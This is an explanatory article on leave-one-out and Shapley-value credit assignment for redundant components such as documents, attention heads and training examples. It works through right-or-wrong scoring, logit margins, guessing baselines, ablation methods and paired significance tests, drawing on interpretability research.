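# Credit for redundant components: leave-one-out and Shapley values when outputs are right or wrong

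## What leave-one-out and Shapley values measure

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value are two ways to divide the credit for a system's output among its parts. Researchers use them to find out how much a word in the input, a training example, a retrieved document or a piece of a neural network matters to an AI system's answer. Both methods compare the system's results with and without a part. Leave-one-out removes a single part from the complete system and records the drop in performance. The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, averages the effect of a part over many combinations of the other parts. The two methods can disagree badly when parts do the same job, even in a system with only two parts.

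Suppose a system answers a question using two documents, A and B, each of which contains the answer. The system is right if it has at least one of them and wrong if it has neither. Removing either document alone changes nothing, because the other still contains the answer. Leave-one-out therefore gives both documents zero credit, although the system needs at least one of them to answer correctly.

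A component is any part that an experimenter can remove and give credit to. Here the components are A and B. A coalition is the set of components left in place when the experimenter removes the rest. Two components make four coalitions: neither, A alone, B alone, and both. The score v(S) is the number the experimenter gives to the output when only the components in coalition S are present. When right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, the empty coalition scores 0 and the other three score 1. A component's marginal contribution is the change in score when it joins a given coalition. For A, this is 1 if it joins the empty coalition and 0 if it joins B.

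Leave-one-out is a component's marginal contribution when it joins last. For A that is v(A and B) − v(B) = 1 − 1 = 0, and B gets 0 too. Add-one-in is the rise in v when one component is restored after all have been removed. For A that is v(A) − v(neither) = 1 − 0 = 1, and B gets 1 too. The credits for a right answer worth 1 therefore add up to 0 under leave-one-out and 2 under add-one-in.

A component's Shapley value is the change in score from adding it, averaged over every order in which the components could be added. If two components, A and B, are redundant, there are two orders. When A is added first, it turns the answer from wrong to right and B adds nothing, so A gets 1 and B gets 0. When B is added first, A gets 0 and B gets 1. Each component's average is 1/2. A component is pivotal in an order if adding it turns the answer from wrong to right. As long as adding a component never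 turns a right answer wrong, a component's Shapley value under right-or-wrong scoring is the share of orders in which that component is pivotal.

In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argue against leave-one-out using the case of two internal representations that play an identical and critical role in a prediction, where one would have been enough. Leave-one-out assigns zero to both, while their Shapley values are equal and above zero.

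### The general formulas

Let N be the full set of n components, and write S + i for coalition S with component i added and N − i for the full set without i. Then:

Leave-one-out of i = v(N) − v(N − i)

Add-one-in of i = v({i}) − v(∅)

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty coalition. For the Shapley value, written φ(i), there are two equivalent formulas. The order form follows the description above:

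φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ (v(P + i) − v(P)), summed over all n! orders

P is the set of components that come before i in the order. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

Many orders put the same set of components ahead of i, and the subset form collects them:

φ(i) = Σ (s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!) × (v(S + i) − v(S)), summed over all coalitions S that lack i

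Here s is the number of components in S. The weight is the fraction of all n! orders in which the components of S come before i and the rest come after it. The s components before i can be arranged in s! ways, and the n − s − 1 components after it in (n − s − 1)! ways.

Suppose a third component, C, reads the documents, so that the answer is right only if C is present together with at least one of A and B. A now changes the score only when it joins C alone. That coalition has size 1 and weight 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6, so A's Shapley value is 1/6, and B's is the same. C changes the score when it joins A alone (1/6), B alone (1/6) or the two together (2! × 0! / 3! = 1/3), so its Shapley value is 2/3. Leave-one-out gives 0 to A, 0 to B and 1 to C. Add-one-in gives 0 to all three, since no component produces a right answer alone.

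Sorting the coalitions by size makes the relation between the measures plain. If m(s) is i's average marginal contribution to coalitions of size s, then

φ(i) = (m(0) + m(1) + … + m(n − 1)) / n

The first term, m(0), is add-one-in and the last, m(n − 1), is leave-one-out. Each has a weight of 1/n in the average. With two components, the Shapley value is the midpoint of the two terms. With a hundred, leave-one-out is only one of a hundred terms. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) shows the same contrast in a table of weights, where the Shapley value gives every coalition size an equal share and leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest. Giving equal weight to every coalition, rather than every size, produces a different measure, the Banzhaf value. Each marginal contribution is itself a leave-one-out score for a subsystem, so the Shapley value is a weighted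 average of leave-one-out scores over all the subsystems that contain the component. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) makes this point for input features.

A Shapley value can come entirely from the middle terms. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) gives the example of a parliament with 100 seats, where a bill needs 51 votes. One party has 35 seats and five small parties have 13 each. The big party is pivotal only when it joins third or fourth. If it joins earlier, the coalition still has fewer than 51 votes, and if it joins later, the small parties before it already have at least 52. It joins third or fourth in a third of all orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3, and each small party's is 2/15. Add-one-in and leave-one-out are both zero for all six parties, because no party can pass a bill alone and no single party's absence can block one.

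### Four axioms and a uniqueness theorem

Other averages are possible, so why this one? Lloyd Shapley's reason was a theorem. He wrote down conditions that a fair division should meet and proved that exactly one division meets them. Serrano gives four such axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the whole gain, v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two components that add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit.
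- Null player: a component that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two scores, a component's credit is the sum of its credits under each.

Shapley's original paper of 1953, *A value for n-person games*, speaks of three axioms, because its version of efficiency already covers null players.

Efficiency holds because adding the components one at a time, in any order, takes the score from v(∅) to v(N). Each change in score is credited to the component just added, so the credits sum to v(N) − v(∅), and averaging over orders preserves that sum. Game theorists usually set v(∅) to zero. In machine learning, a system with all its components removed may still sometimes guess right, so Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, keep the subtraction in their statement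 of the axiom.

Additivity is useful when an experimenter scores many questions. Accuracy is the average of the right-or-wrong scores on individual questions, so a component's Shapley value for accuracy is the average of its Shapley values on those questions.

Leave-one-out satisfies every axiom on the list except efficiency. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, place it among the semivalues, a family of measures that keep the other three axioms and drop efficiency. Its values need not sum to the total being divided. They sum to 0 for two documents that each contain the answer, and to 2 for two components that the answer needs jointly, although there is one right answer to account for in both cases. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, list null player, symmetry and additivity as the conditions for an equitable valuation and mistakenly state that leave-one-out does not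 satisfy them. In the case of symmetry, for example, if i and j add the same amount to every coalition, the system scores the same without i as without j, so leave-one-out gives them equal values.

An experimenter who wants to say what fraction of a result came from each component needs credits that add up to the whole. Someone who only wants a ranking may not need this. Wang and Jia note that efficiency, the axiom requiring credits to add up, is the most contested of the four Shapley axioms in machine learning.

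### Redundancy and joint necessity

Components are redundant when each can replace the others, so that removing one lowers the score little or not at all while the others remain. In the opposite case, joint necessity, the answer requires both A and B, as when one document names a person's employer and the other gives the employer's address. The score is then 0 for every coalition except the full one.

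| | Either one is enough | The answer needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Add-one-in | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

As the bottom row shows, the Shapley value gives credit to components that leave-one-out scores at zero, but it gives the same numbers for two components that can replace each other and for two that are useless apart. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves the first case for two models whose responses are identical. Each gets a Shapley value of 1/2, although either model adds nothing once the other is there. A Shapley value of 1/2 is therefore no evidence that removing the component would make the system worse. With only two components, leave-one-out and add-one-in together distinguish the table's columns, but the Shapley value averages the two measures and loses the distinction.

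Leave-one-out does not distinguish a redundant component from an idle one. If we add a third document, D, on an unrelated topic to the system with documents A and B, leave-one-out is zero for all three. The Shapley value is 1/2 each for A and B, and 0 for D.

If any one of m components is enough, each has a Shapley value of 1/m, because whichever comes first in a random order gets all the credit and each is equally likely to come first. With two or more such components, every leave-one-out value is zero. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, derive the same pattern for interchangeable training examples. Each example's Shapley value is an equal share of the group's value, and its leave-one-out value is exactly zero once the group has two members. When Zhang and colleagues copied every point in a small training set, all the leave-one-out values went to zero,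 but most of the Shapley values that had been positive or negative remained so. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes leave-one-out values also falling to zero in teams of language-model agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks) when every agent has a clone.

Redundancy also depends on the score and the question. Two documents may both contain the answer to one question, while each is needed to answer another. Their leave-one-out values over the whole set of questions are then small but not zero.

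### Attention heads, ablation and logits

Many experiments on redundancy examine the internal parts of neural networks, mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, each with several attention heads. A head selects information from some positions in the text, processes it, and copies the result to another position, where later layers can use it.

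Researchers can't remove a head from a network the way they would withhold a document, so they ablate it by running the network with the head's output replaced by something uninformative. The replacement may be zero, the head's average output over many inputs, or its output on a different input. They don't retrain or otherwise change the rest of the network.

A language model computes a number called a logit for every candidate next word, then converts the logits into probabilities, with higher logits giving higher probabilities. The difference between the right word's logit and a rival's is called a margin. It is a continuous score, so it can fall even while the answer stays right.

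*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had identified three attention heads that help write the correct name. In the intact network, the correct name leads its rival by 2.57. Ablating all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would suggest. These heads are redundant in a looser sense than two copies of a document, since the backups do little of this work until the main heads are ablated.

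The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that ablation studies consistently find a few critical heads and a majority that the network can do without. Ablating only one of those dispensable heads does not show whether it is idle or has a substitute.

### From game theory to features, data and neurons

To apply the Shapley value in machine learning, researchers treat whatever they want to credit as the players and the score as the payoff. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to input features under the name SHAP. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives an example in which an image is divided into four blocks, each block is a player, and absent blocks are blacked out. It also gives a counterexample to Lundberg and Lee's claim that their version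 of the uniqueness theorem does not need the symmetry axiom. Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied the Shapley value to training data. In their work, v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on the examples in S, so each new coalition requires another round of training.

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) then treated the 17,216 filters inside an image classifier as players. A filter is a unit that responds to one visual pattern, and Ghorbani and Zou removed one by fixing its output at its average. Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut the classifier's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty cut it to 8%. Removing twenty filters picked at random made no difference.

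## Scoring an output as right or wrong

Whether two components count as redundant depends on the score as well as on the system. An experimenter therefore has to choose what the score v(S) measures before removing anything. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the definition of v as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. If the experimenter can read the model's logits, v can be the margin, which is the right answer's logit minus its rival's. It can also be correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

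### How a threshold creates and hides redundancy

Suppose three attention heads each add 1.0 to the margin, and the rest of the network contributes a fixed offset of −1.5. The answer is right if the margin is above 0. With all three heads the margin is 1.5. It falls to 0.5 without one head, to −0.5 without two, and to −1.5 without any.

Removing any one of the three heads lowers the margin from 1.5 to 0.5, so each head has a leave-one-out value of 1.0 for margin. The answer is still right at a margin of 0.5, so each head's leave-one-out value for correctness is 0. Each head's Shapley value for correctness is 1/3, because the answer becomes right when the second head is added and each head is second in a third of the orders.

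Each of these heads adds 1.0 to the margin whether or not the others are present, and nothing in the network compensates when one is removed. They are redundant only because the full margin is larger than a right answer requires. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, ablating the three heads that help write the correct name hardly changed the margin, because backup heads, which Kevin Wang and colleagues had discovered in 2022, compensated. Scoring by correctness would give values at or near zero in both cases, while scoring by the margin distinguishes them.

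When every component adds a fixed amount to the margin, as here, add-one-in, leave-one-out and the Shapley value all equal that amount, because the component's marginal contribution is the same in every coalition. Any disagreement between the methods under correctness scoring therefore comes from the threshold. Scoring such a sum as right or wrong makes it a weighted vote like Serrano's parliament, with margin contributions in place of seats.

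The threshold can also make a trivial component look essential. Suppose A adds 2.0 to the margin and B adds 0.1, with an offset of −2.05. Together they bring the margin to 0.05, so the answer is right. The margin is −0.05 with A alone and −1.95 with B alone, so removing either one makes the answer wrong. When the output is scored as right or wrong, A and B each have a leave-one-out value of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/2, although A adds twenty times as much to the margin as B.

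Scoring by correctness can also hide real overlap. Suppose A and B each add 1.0 to the margin alone but only 1.2 together, and the offset is −1.1. Measured by margin, they are largely redundant, because whichever is added first contributes 1.0 and the other contributes only 0.2. But the output is right only when both are present, because the margin is −0.1 with one and 0.1 with both. An experimenter who looked only at correctness would classify the pair as jointly necessary.

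Something close to the three-heads case occurs in real models. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ablated groups of attention heads in three language models with about a billion active parameters each. When OLMoE completed sentences of the "Mary and John went to the store" kind, ablating five heads that attend to the wrong name cut the average margin from 3.95 to 0.95, but accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points. When OLMo had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, ablating five heads lowered the margin by 1.98 but accuracy by only 0.6 points. Xu tested twelve combinations of model and task, and in most of the others, ablating some group of heads had a large effect on accuracy as well as the margin.

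### What accuracy averages

On a single question, a component's leave-one-out value for correctness can only be 1, 0 or −1. It is 1 if the component is necessary, meaning that the system is right with it and wrong without it. It is −1 if the component does harm, so that the system is wrong with it and right without it. Averaged over questions, this gives

Leave-one-out for accuracy = share of questions where the component is necessary − share where it does harm

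Removing a component that is necessary on 5% of questions and harmful on another 5% changes the verdict on 10% of questions. But its leave-one-out value is 0, the same as an idle component's.

Some components make a model much less accurate. In each prompt, Xu told the model Pythia 1B where two people live and asked for one person's city. Ablating five attention heads together raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, and ablating any one of them alone raised it by 13 to 23 points.

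The best measurements of cancellation come from research on compression, which saves memory by storing a model's weights less precisely or removing parts of the model. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "flips" for answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. As they removed more of the last layers of Llama2-13b, its accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test, barely changed, but the number of flips rose almost linearly.

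In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 school mathematics problems. From the first version to the second, 9.1% of the answers went from right to wrong and 8.5% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 0.58 points. This was the most extreme of eight such comparisons, but models with similar accuracy generally differ in which questions they get right. In public records of 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, Singh found 145 with identical accuracy, and the two models differed in this way in 128 of them.

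Dutta and colleagues attribute the many wrong answers that damage corrects to the model's weaker preference for its chosen option when it is wrong. For Llama2-70b on MMLU, the chosen option led the runner-up by 0.76 in probability on average when the answer was right and by 0.43 when it was wrong. Wrong answers therefore change more easily, and one compression method changed 13.2% of them but only 5.0% of the right ones. A wrong answer that changes has roughly a one in three chance of becoming correct. If ablation disturbs a model in a similar way, some of the apparent harm in a leave-one-out value is due to chance, and a −1 on one question is weak evidence that the component was pushing the model toward a wrong answer there.

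A few outputs flip between right and wrong even when no component is removed. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) counts these flips by rerunning an unaltered model with its inputs grouped and ordered differently. The same check would suit ablation experiments.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the questions near the threshold. If a component always adds 1.0 to the margin, removing it turns an answer from right to wrong exactly when the full margin is above 0 and no more than 1.0. The component's leave-one-out value is small on an easy test with few such questions, but the same component can look important on a harder test. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found this dependence when it changed only the order of the options in multiple-choice questions. In pairs of questions where only one answer changed, the question whose answer changed had the smaller gap between its two leading options typically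 85% of the time.

A component's Shapley value for accuracy is the mean of its Shapley values on the individual questions, so components with very different roles can have the same value.

Suppose that, out of 100 questions, document A and another document each contain the answer to 60, only A contains the answer to 20, and A is irrelevant to the other 20. A's Shapley value per question is 1/2 in the first group, 1 in the second and 0 in the third, so its Shapley value for accuracy is 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5. Its leave-one-out value for accuracy is 0.2, all of it from the second group. A document that was solely responsible for half the answers and irrelevant to the rest would also have a Shapley value of 0.5 for accuracy, even though its Shapley values on individual questions would differ from A's.

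Shapley values can also cancel when averaged across questions. If adding a component sometimes turns a right answer wrong, its value is the share of orders in which it turns the answer right minus the share in which it turns it wrong, so it can be negative on some questions. Continuous scores can cancel too. A margin that rises by 2 on one question and falls by 2 on another averages to no change. Dutta and colleagues make the same criticism of perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text.

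### The guessing baseline

On questions with four options, a system with every component removed still guesses right about a quarter of the time, so v(∅) is about 0.25 and the Shapley values sum to the full system's accuracy minus v(∅).

Suppose either of two documents is enough for a right answer, and the system guesses among four options when it has neither. The expected score is 0.25 with no documents and 1 with one or both. The documents split the 0.75 gain equally, so each has a Shapley value of 0.375. Leave-one-out still gives both 0, because it never removes both documents at once.

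The empty coalition's score of 0.25 is an average over questions. A model that always picks its most likely option gives the same answer every time, so on any one question the empty coalition scores 0 or 1. If the model guesses right with no documents and stays right as they are added, neither document turns a wrong answer right, so both get a Shapley value of 0. On the other three quarters of the questions, each document gets 1/2, so the average is again 0.375.

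However, models do not guess evenly. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* shows that part of the skew in models' answers comes from a prior bias toward some option letters. A model that chooses A whenever it has no information about the answer has a baseline equal to the share of questions whose answer is A, which need not be a quarter. Measuring the empty system's accuracy is therefore safer than assuming it is one divided by the number of options.

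Some experimenters may prefer to rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. Subtracting the baseline of 0.25 from every coalition's score changes no marginal contribution. Dividing by 0.75 multiplies all the credits by the same factor, so the ranking of components stays the same. *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals* (Kalai and Lifshitz, 2025) lists this scaling property of the Shapley value alongside the axioms.

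Margins also have a baseline. In the three-heads example, the margin is −1.5 with none of the heads and 1.5 with all three, so the Shapley values for the margin add up to the difference, 3.0.

### Sampled answers

Many systems sample their output, picking each next word at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same coalition can be right on one run and wrong on the next. The natural score is then the probability of a right answer, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

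If the only candidates are the right answer and one rival, the probability of the right answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)). The three-head system is right with probability 0.82 when complete, 0.62 with two heads, 0.38 with one and 0.18 with none. Each head has a leave-one-out value of 0.20 and a Shapley value of 0.21, compared with 0 and 1/3 under strict right-or-wrong scoring.

| | Margin: leave-one-out, Shapley | Correctness: leave-one-out, Shapley | Probability of a right answer: leave-one-out, Shapley |
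|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three heads adding 1.0, offset −1.5 | 1.0, 1.0 | 0, 0.33 | 0.20, 0.21 |
| A, adding 2.0, offset −2.05 | 2.0, 2.0 | 1, 0.5 | 0.39, 0.38 |
| B, adding 0.1, same system as A | 0.1, 0.1 | 1, 0.5 | 0.025, 0.018 |

Sampling turns the step into a slope, which removes most of the disagreement between the two methods in these examples. The large gap between A and B also returns. The slope's steepness depends on the temperature, which divides the logits before the system samples. At a temperature of 0.1, the three heads nearly return to their original values, with a leave-one-out value of 0.007 and a Shapley value of 0.33. Taking the majority answer from many samples also makes the slope steeper.

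Probability and the margin are on different scales. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Without the logits, an experimenter has to estimate the probability by running each coalition repeatedly and counting right answers. This adds statistical error, which matters most for small effects. It would take thousands of runs to tell B's 0.025 from zero. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a newsletter post about applying Shapley values to language models, estimates that explaining a single output token takes a couple of hundred model calls or more, and lists output variability among the factors that increase this number.

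### The case for each score

The main argument for using margins is that they measure partial effects. A right-or-wrong score misses a component that strengthens the right answer without deciding it, as it missed the three heads.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested how much right-or-wrong scoring matters at the extremes of performance. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the items right on a task of copying a four-word sequence, and 0.0% on simple addition. Accuracy cannot fall below 0%, so no ablation can appear to do damage on the addition task. When accuracy is near 100%, severe damage can lower it, but it may stay the same if the model only becomes less confident in the right answer. Huang therefore scored heads using the logarithm of the probability the model gives the right continuation. On held-out examples, ablating one of the five most important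 heads for the copying task lowered this score by 0.41 on average, equivalent to cutting the probability by about a third, compared with 0.03 for randomly chosen heads.

Even when accuracy is above the floor, it can't fall far if it starts low. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports an ablation that cut accuracy from 1.0% to 0.25%, which is a quarter of its former level but a drop of only 0.75 percentage points.

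Margins also suit transformers because each component adds its output to a running total from which the model computes its logits. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that a component can easily raise the margin by a fixed amount, but not a probability. A fixed contribution therefore gets a similar margin score whatever the other components contribute.

However, a margin compares the right answer with one chosen wrong answer, and a different answer may have the highest logit. Before any ablation, OLMoE gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong name on 99.6% of Xu's name-completion prompts. It was right on only 58.6% of them, because on about 41% a punctuation mark or another word, such as a function word, had a higher logit than both names. The average margin was still well above zero, at 3.95. Measuring the lead over the strongest competitor instead makes the margin positive exactly when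 the answer is right. But the strongest competitor can change from one coalition to the next, and the contributions then no longer simply add up.

A margin can also rise for the wrong reason. Researchers often alter a prompt so that the model favours the rival answer, then restore components one at a time to see which bring the right answer back. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that anything that merely breaks the model, pushing its probabilities towards uniform, will lower the rival's score and so improve the margin. They suggest checking the two answers' logits separately.

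Longer answers are harder to score. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls the difference in logits the canonical statistic for the name-completion task, but when the answer is a country name of several tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), it computes the margin for the first token only. A proof or a computer program can be right or wrong as a whole, but there is no obvious single rival answer to compute a margin against.

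The main argument for scoring outputs by correctness is that people who use a system care whether its answers are right. If a margin drops from 3.95 to 0.95 and accuracy stays the same, the change doesn't matter to anyone reading the most likely answer.

Correctness can also be scored when the logits are unavailable. According to *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, some closed models, including GPT-5 and Claude, provide no log-probabilities, and others provide them only for the top few tokens. An experimenter can still calculate Shapley values by checking whether a fixed answer is the model's top answer, but this detects only changes in the top answer, so the results are much rougher. For teams of agents and pipelines that retrieve documents, where the output is finished text, correctness is often the only practical choice.

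Whether an output is scored as right can depend on the rule used to extract its answer. Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final number from a model's written solutions, and accuracy on the same text rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If removing a component makes a model phrase its answers differently, a strict extraction rule could count right answers as wrong and give the component credit for formatting.

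### Recommendations from interpretability research

Advice on how to score outputs grew out of activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another run. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared scores by restoring the original activations of single components in GPT-2 models run on altered prompts. They recommended the logit difference over probability, partly because probability can miss components that hurt performance.

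A continuous score can also have a floor, as in Zhang and Nanda's example of a head in GPT-2 small known to work against the right name. In the altered run, the right name already had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring the head could lower it by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for negative effects meant about −0.027 or lower. This head's effect was −0.022, so they did not detect it using probability, though they did using the logit difference.

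Heimersheim and Nanda extended the advice the next year. They argue that many components usually contribute to an answer, and that a right-or-wrong score may make real contributors look unimportant because none of them crosses the threshold alone. It may also make one contributor look like the whole explanation because it happened to push the total over the threshold. They recommend continuous scores for exploration and trust the logit difference most when scores disagree. They consider accuracy a good fit for confirming that a proposed set of components does the task, since it is in some sense "the metric we care about".

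Later researchers have not settled on one score. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that early work used the logit difference, while some researchers prefer the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole distribution over next words has moved. Others prefer accuracy because the KL divergence gives weight to words irrelevant to the task. Chen and colleagues report both the KL divergence and accuracy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the KL divergence to decide which connections to prune from a network and then accuracy to evaluate what is left, in line with the distinction between exploring and confirming.

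Guidance from 2026 favours reporting several scores and relying mainly on a continuous one. Xu calls accuracy the wrong primary metric for ablation studies and recommends reporting changes in both accuracy and margin. Huang recommends a continuous score that is not near its floor or ceiling. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* recommends first checking that all the scores move in the expected direction, then relying mainly on the right answer's logit, with accuracy as corroboration. These tests used small models, from GPT-2 small to models with about a billion active parameters, so it is still unclear how often ablations in larger models change the margin but not accuracy.

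All of this advice concerns experiments that remove or restore one component, or one chosen group, at a time. The problem is somewhat different with Shapley values, which add up to v(N) − v(∅) and so cannot all be zero when the full system is right and the empty one is wrong. The three heads that leave-one-out misses under correctness scoring still get 1/3 each. The sizes of the values are less trustworthy, since B gets the same 1/2 as A although it contributes only a twentieth as much. Averaging over more orders would not change that.

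## Removing one component at a time

A leave-one-out experiment takes one run of the full system and one further run for each component:

1. Choose the questions, the scoring rule and the way of removing components, and keep all three the same throughout.
2. Run the full system on every question and record which answers are right.
3. Remove one component, run the system on the same questions, and count the answers that turn from right to wrong and those that turn from wrong to right.
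4. Put the component back and repeat step 3 with the next one.

To get a component's leave-one-out value for accuracy, subtract the number of answers that its removal changes from wrong to right from the number it changes from right to wrong, then divide the difference by the number of questions. Reporting both counts takes no extra computation and shows how much the two kinds of change cancel out.

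Removing each attention head in turn from a transformer with L layers of H heads takes L × H runs. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* traces the procedure to Michel and colleagues, who tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT this way in 2019. The procedure now takes little time. Gong and colleagues ran it on 48 prompts with a single graphics processor, and it took 2.9 seconds for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and three minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters.

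### The paired test

Suppose that removing a component from a system turns 12 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 8 in 1,000, or 0.8 percentage points. If b answers turn wrong and c turn right out of n, the standard error of the drop is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here the standard error is √(16 − 0.064) / 1,000, or about 0.4 points, so the drop is two standard errors from zero, which is borderline evidence. With only 16 flips, an exact calculation is safer. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time.

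The pairing matters because an experimenter who kept only the two accuracies, say 80.0% and 79.2%, would have to treat them as results from separate sets of questions. The standard error of the difference would then be 1.8 points, and a drop of 0.8 points could not be distinguished from chance.

Even if no answer flips in 1,000, the true flip rate could be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. When an experimenter tests 144 heads at the 5% level, about seven can appear significant by chance even if no head matters. The largest measured drop is probably partly due to chance as well, so that head is worth measuring again on new questions.

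### What a 1, a 0 or a −1 means

On a single question, a leave-one-out value of −1 means that removing the component corrected a wrong answer, and a value of 1 means that the component was necessary for a right answer, given all the others. If the full system is right and the value is 0, the component was either irrelevant or replaceable, and leave-one-out cannot distinguish these two cases.

Could an experimenter resolve a zero by examining the component more closely in the intact network? Gong and colleagues prove that this can fail. Their example has a main component q, a backup b and an idle component n, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when removed. Together they contribute

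q + (1 − q) × b

to the output, and n does not appear in the formula. While q is 1, the second term is zero whatever the value of b. Removing b changes nothing, and neither does adjusting it slightly. In the intact network b and n therefore have the same activation, the same gradient (the rate at which the output changes with the activation) and the same leave-one-out value. Once q is gone, the contribution is simply b, so removing b now destroys it, while removing n still does nothing. The main component also has a leave-one-out value of 0, because b covers for it, although q does all the work in the intact network.

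### Ways of removing a component

Later layers always take an attention head's output as input, so an experimenter who removes a head has to choose which numbers to put in its place.

Zero is the simplest replacement for a removed component's output, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over many inputs and its deviation from that average on the current input. Setting the output to zero deletes both parts, while substituting the average deletes only the deviation. Suppose one number in a head's output averages 5.0 and is 5.2 on the current question. Substituting the average changes it by 0.2, while setting it to zero changes it by 5.2. Later layers that have always received something near 5 may fail when they receive zero, for reasons unrelated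 to the question.

Resampling replaces the head's output with its output from a run on another input. The replacement is realistic by itself, but it may not fit with the rest of the network, which is still processing the original input. The result also depends on which other input is used, so experimenters have to average over several. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that any ablation can produce a combination of activations that no real input would cause.

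Rushing and Nanda also found that ablating one component can change the scale of the other components' contributions. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides its running total by a number proportional to the total's overall size, a step called normalisation. Removing a head usually shrinks the total, so the model divides by a smaller number and the other components' contributions come out larger. Rushing and Nanda measured the divisor for one head in the small model Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where that head contributed most. The divisor shrank on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with a resampled value, on 99% when they used an average and on all of them when they used zero. They also tested a head in the last layer, where only normalisation could compensate for its removal. Setting that head's output to zero sometimes raised the right token's logit,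 even though the head had been supporting that token. They suggest either not replacing outputs with zero or holding the divisor at its original value.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists two more options. One adds random noise to the model's input. The other, "optimal ablation", replaces the component with the constant that least harms the model's predictions.

Retraining the system without the component avoids abnormal activations, because the remaining parts adapt to its absence, but they may also learn to perform its function. Retraining therefore tests whether a system needs the component to learn the task, and a head that the existing network needs may score zero. It also requires a training run for every component, and random differences between runs add to the error.

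The choice of replacement value often makes little difference when an experimenter removes only a few parts. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for a set of school mathematics problems reduced performance by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages, a gap smaller than the variation between samples of questions. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), experimenters removed the components they had identified as necessary for a prediction, and the results with zeros, averages and resampled values differed by no more than seven percentage points.

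The results were very different in the reverse experiment, which kept only the identified components and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were resampled values. *Through the Looking Glass* explains that zeros give a flattering result because they also delete the components that push against the answer. Leave-one-out replaces only one component at a time, so this problem affects it less than the Shapley value, which also needs scores for coalitions with most of the system missing.

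### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put zeros, averages and resampled values on a single scale. They pair each prompt with a partner that has the opposite answer, such as a true statement and a false version of it. Let m be the midpoint between a component's activations on the two prompts, and let Δ be its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original. Replacing the activation with a value v then amounts to a dose

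λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two prompts, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

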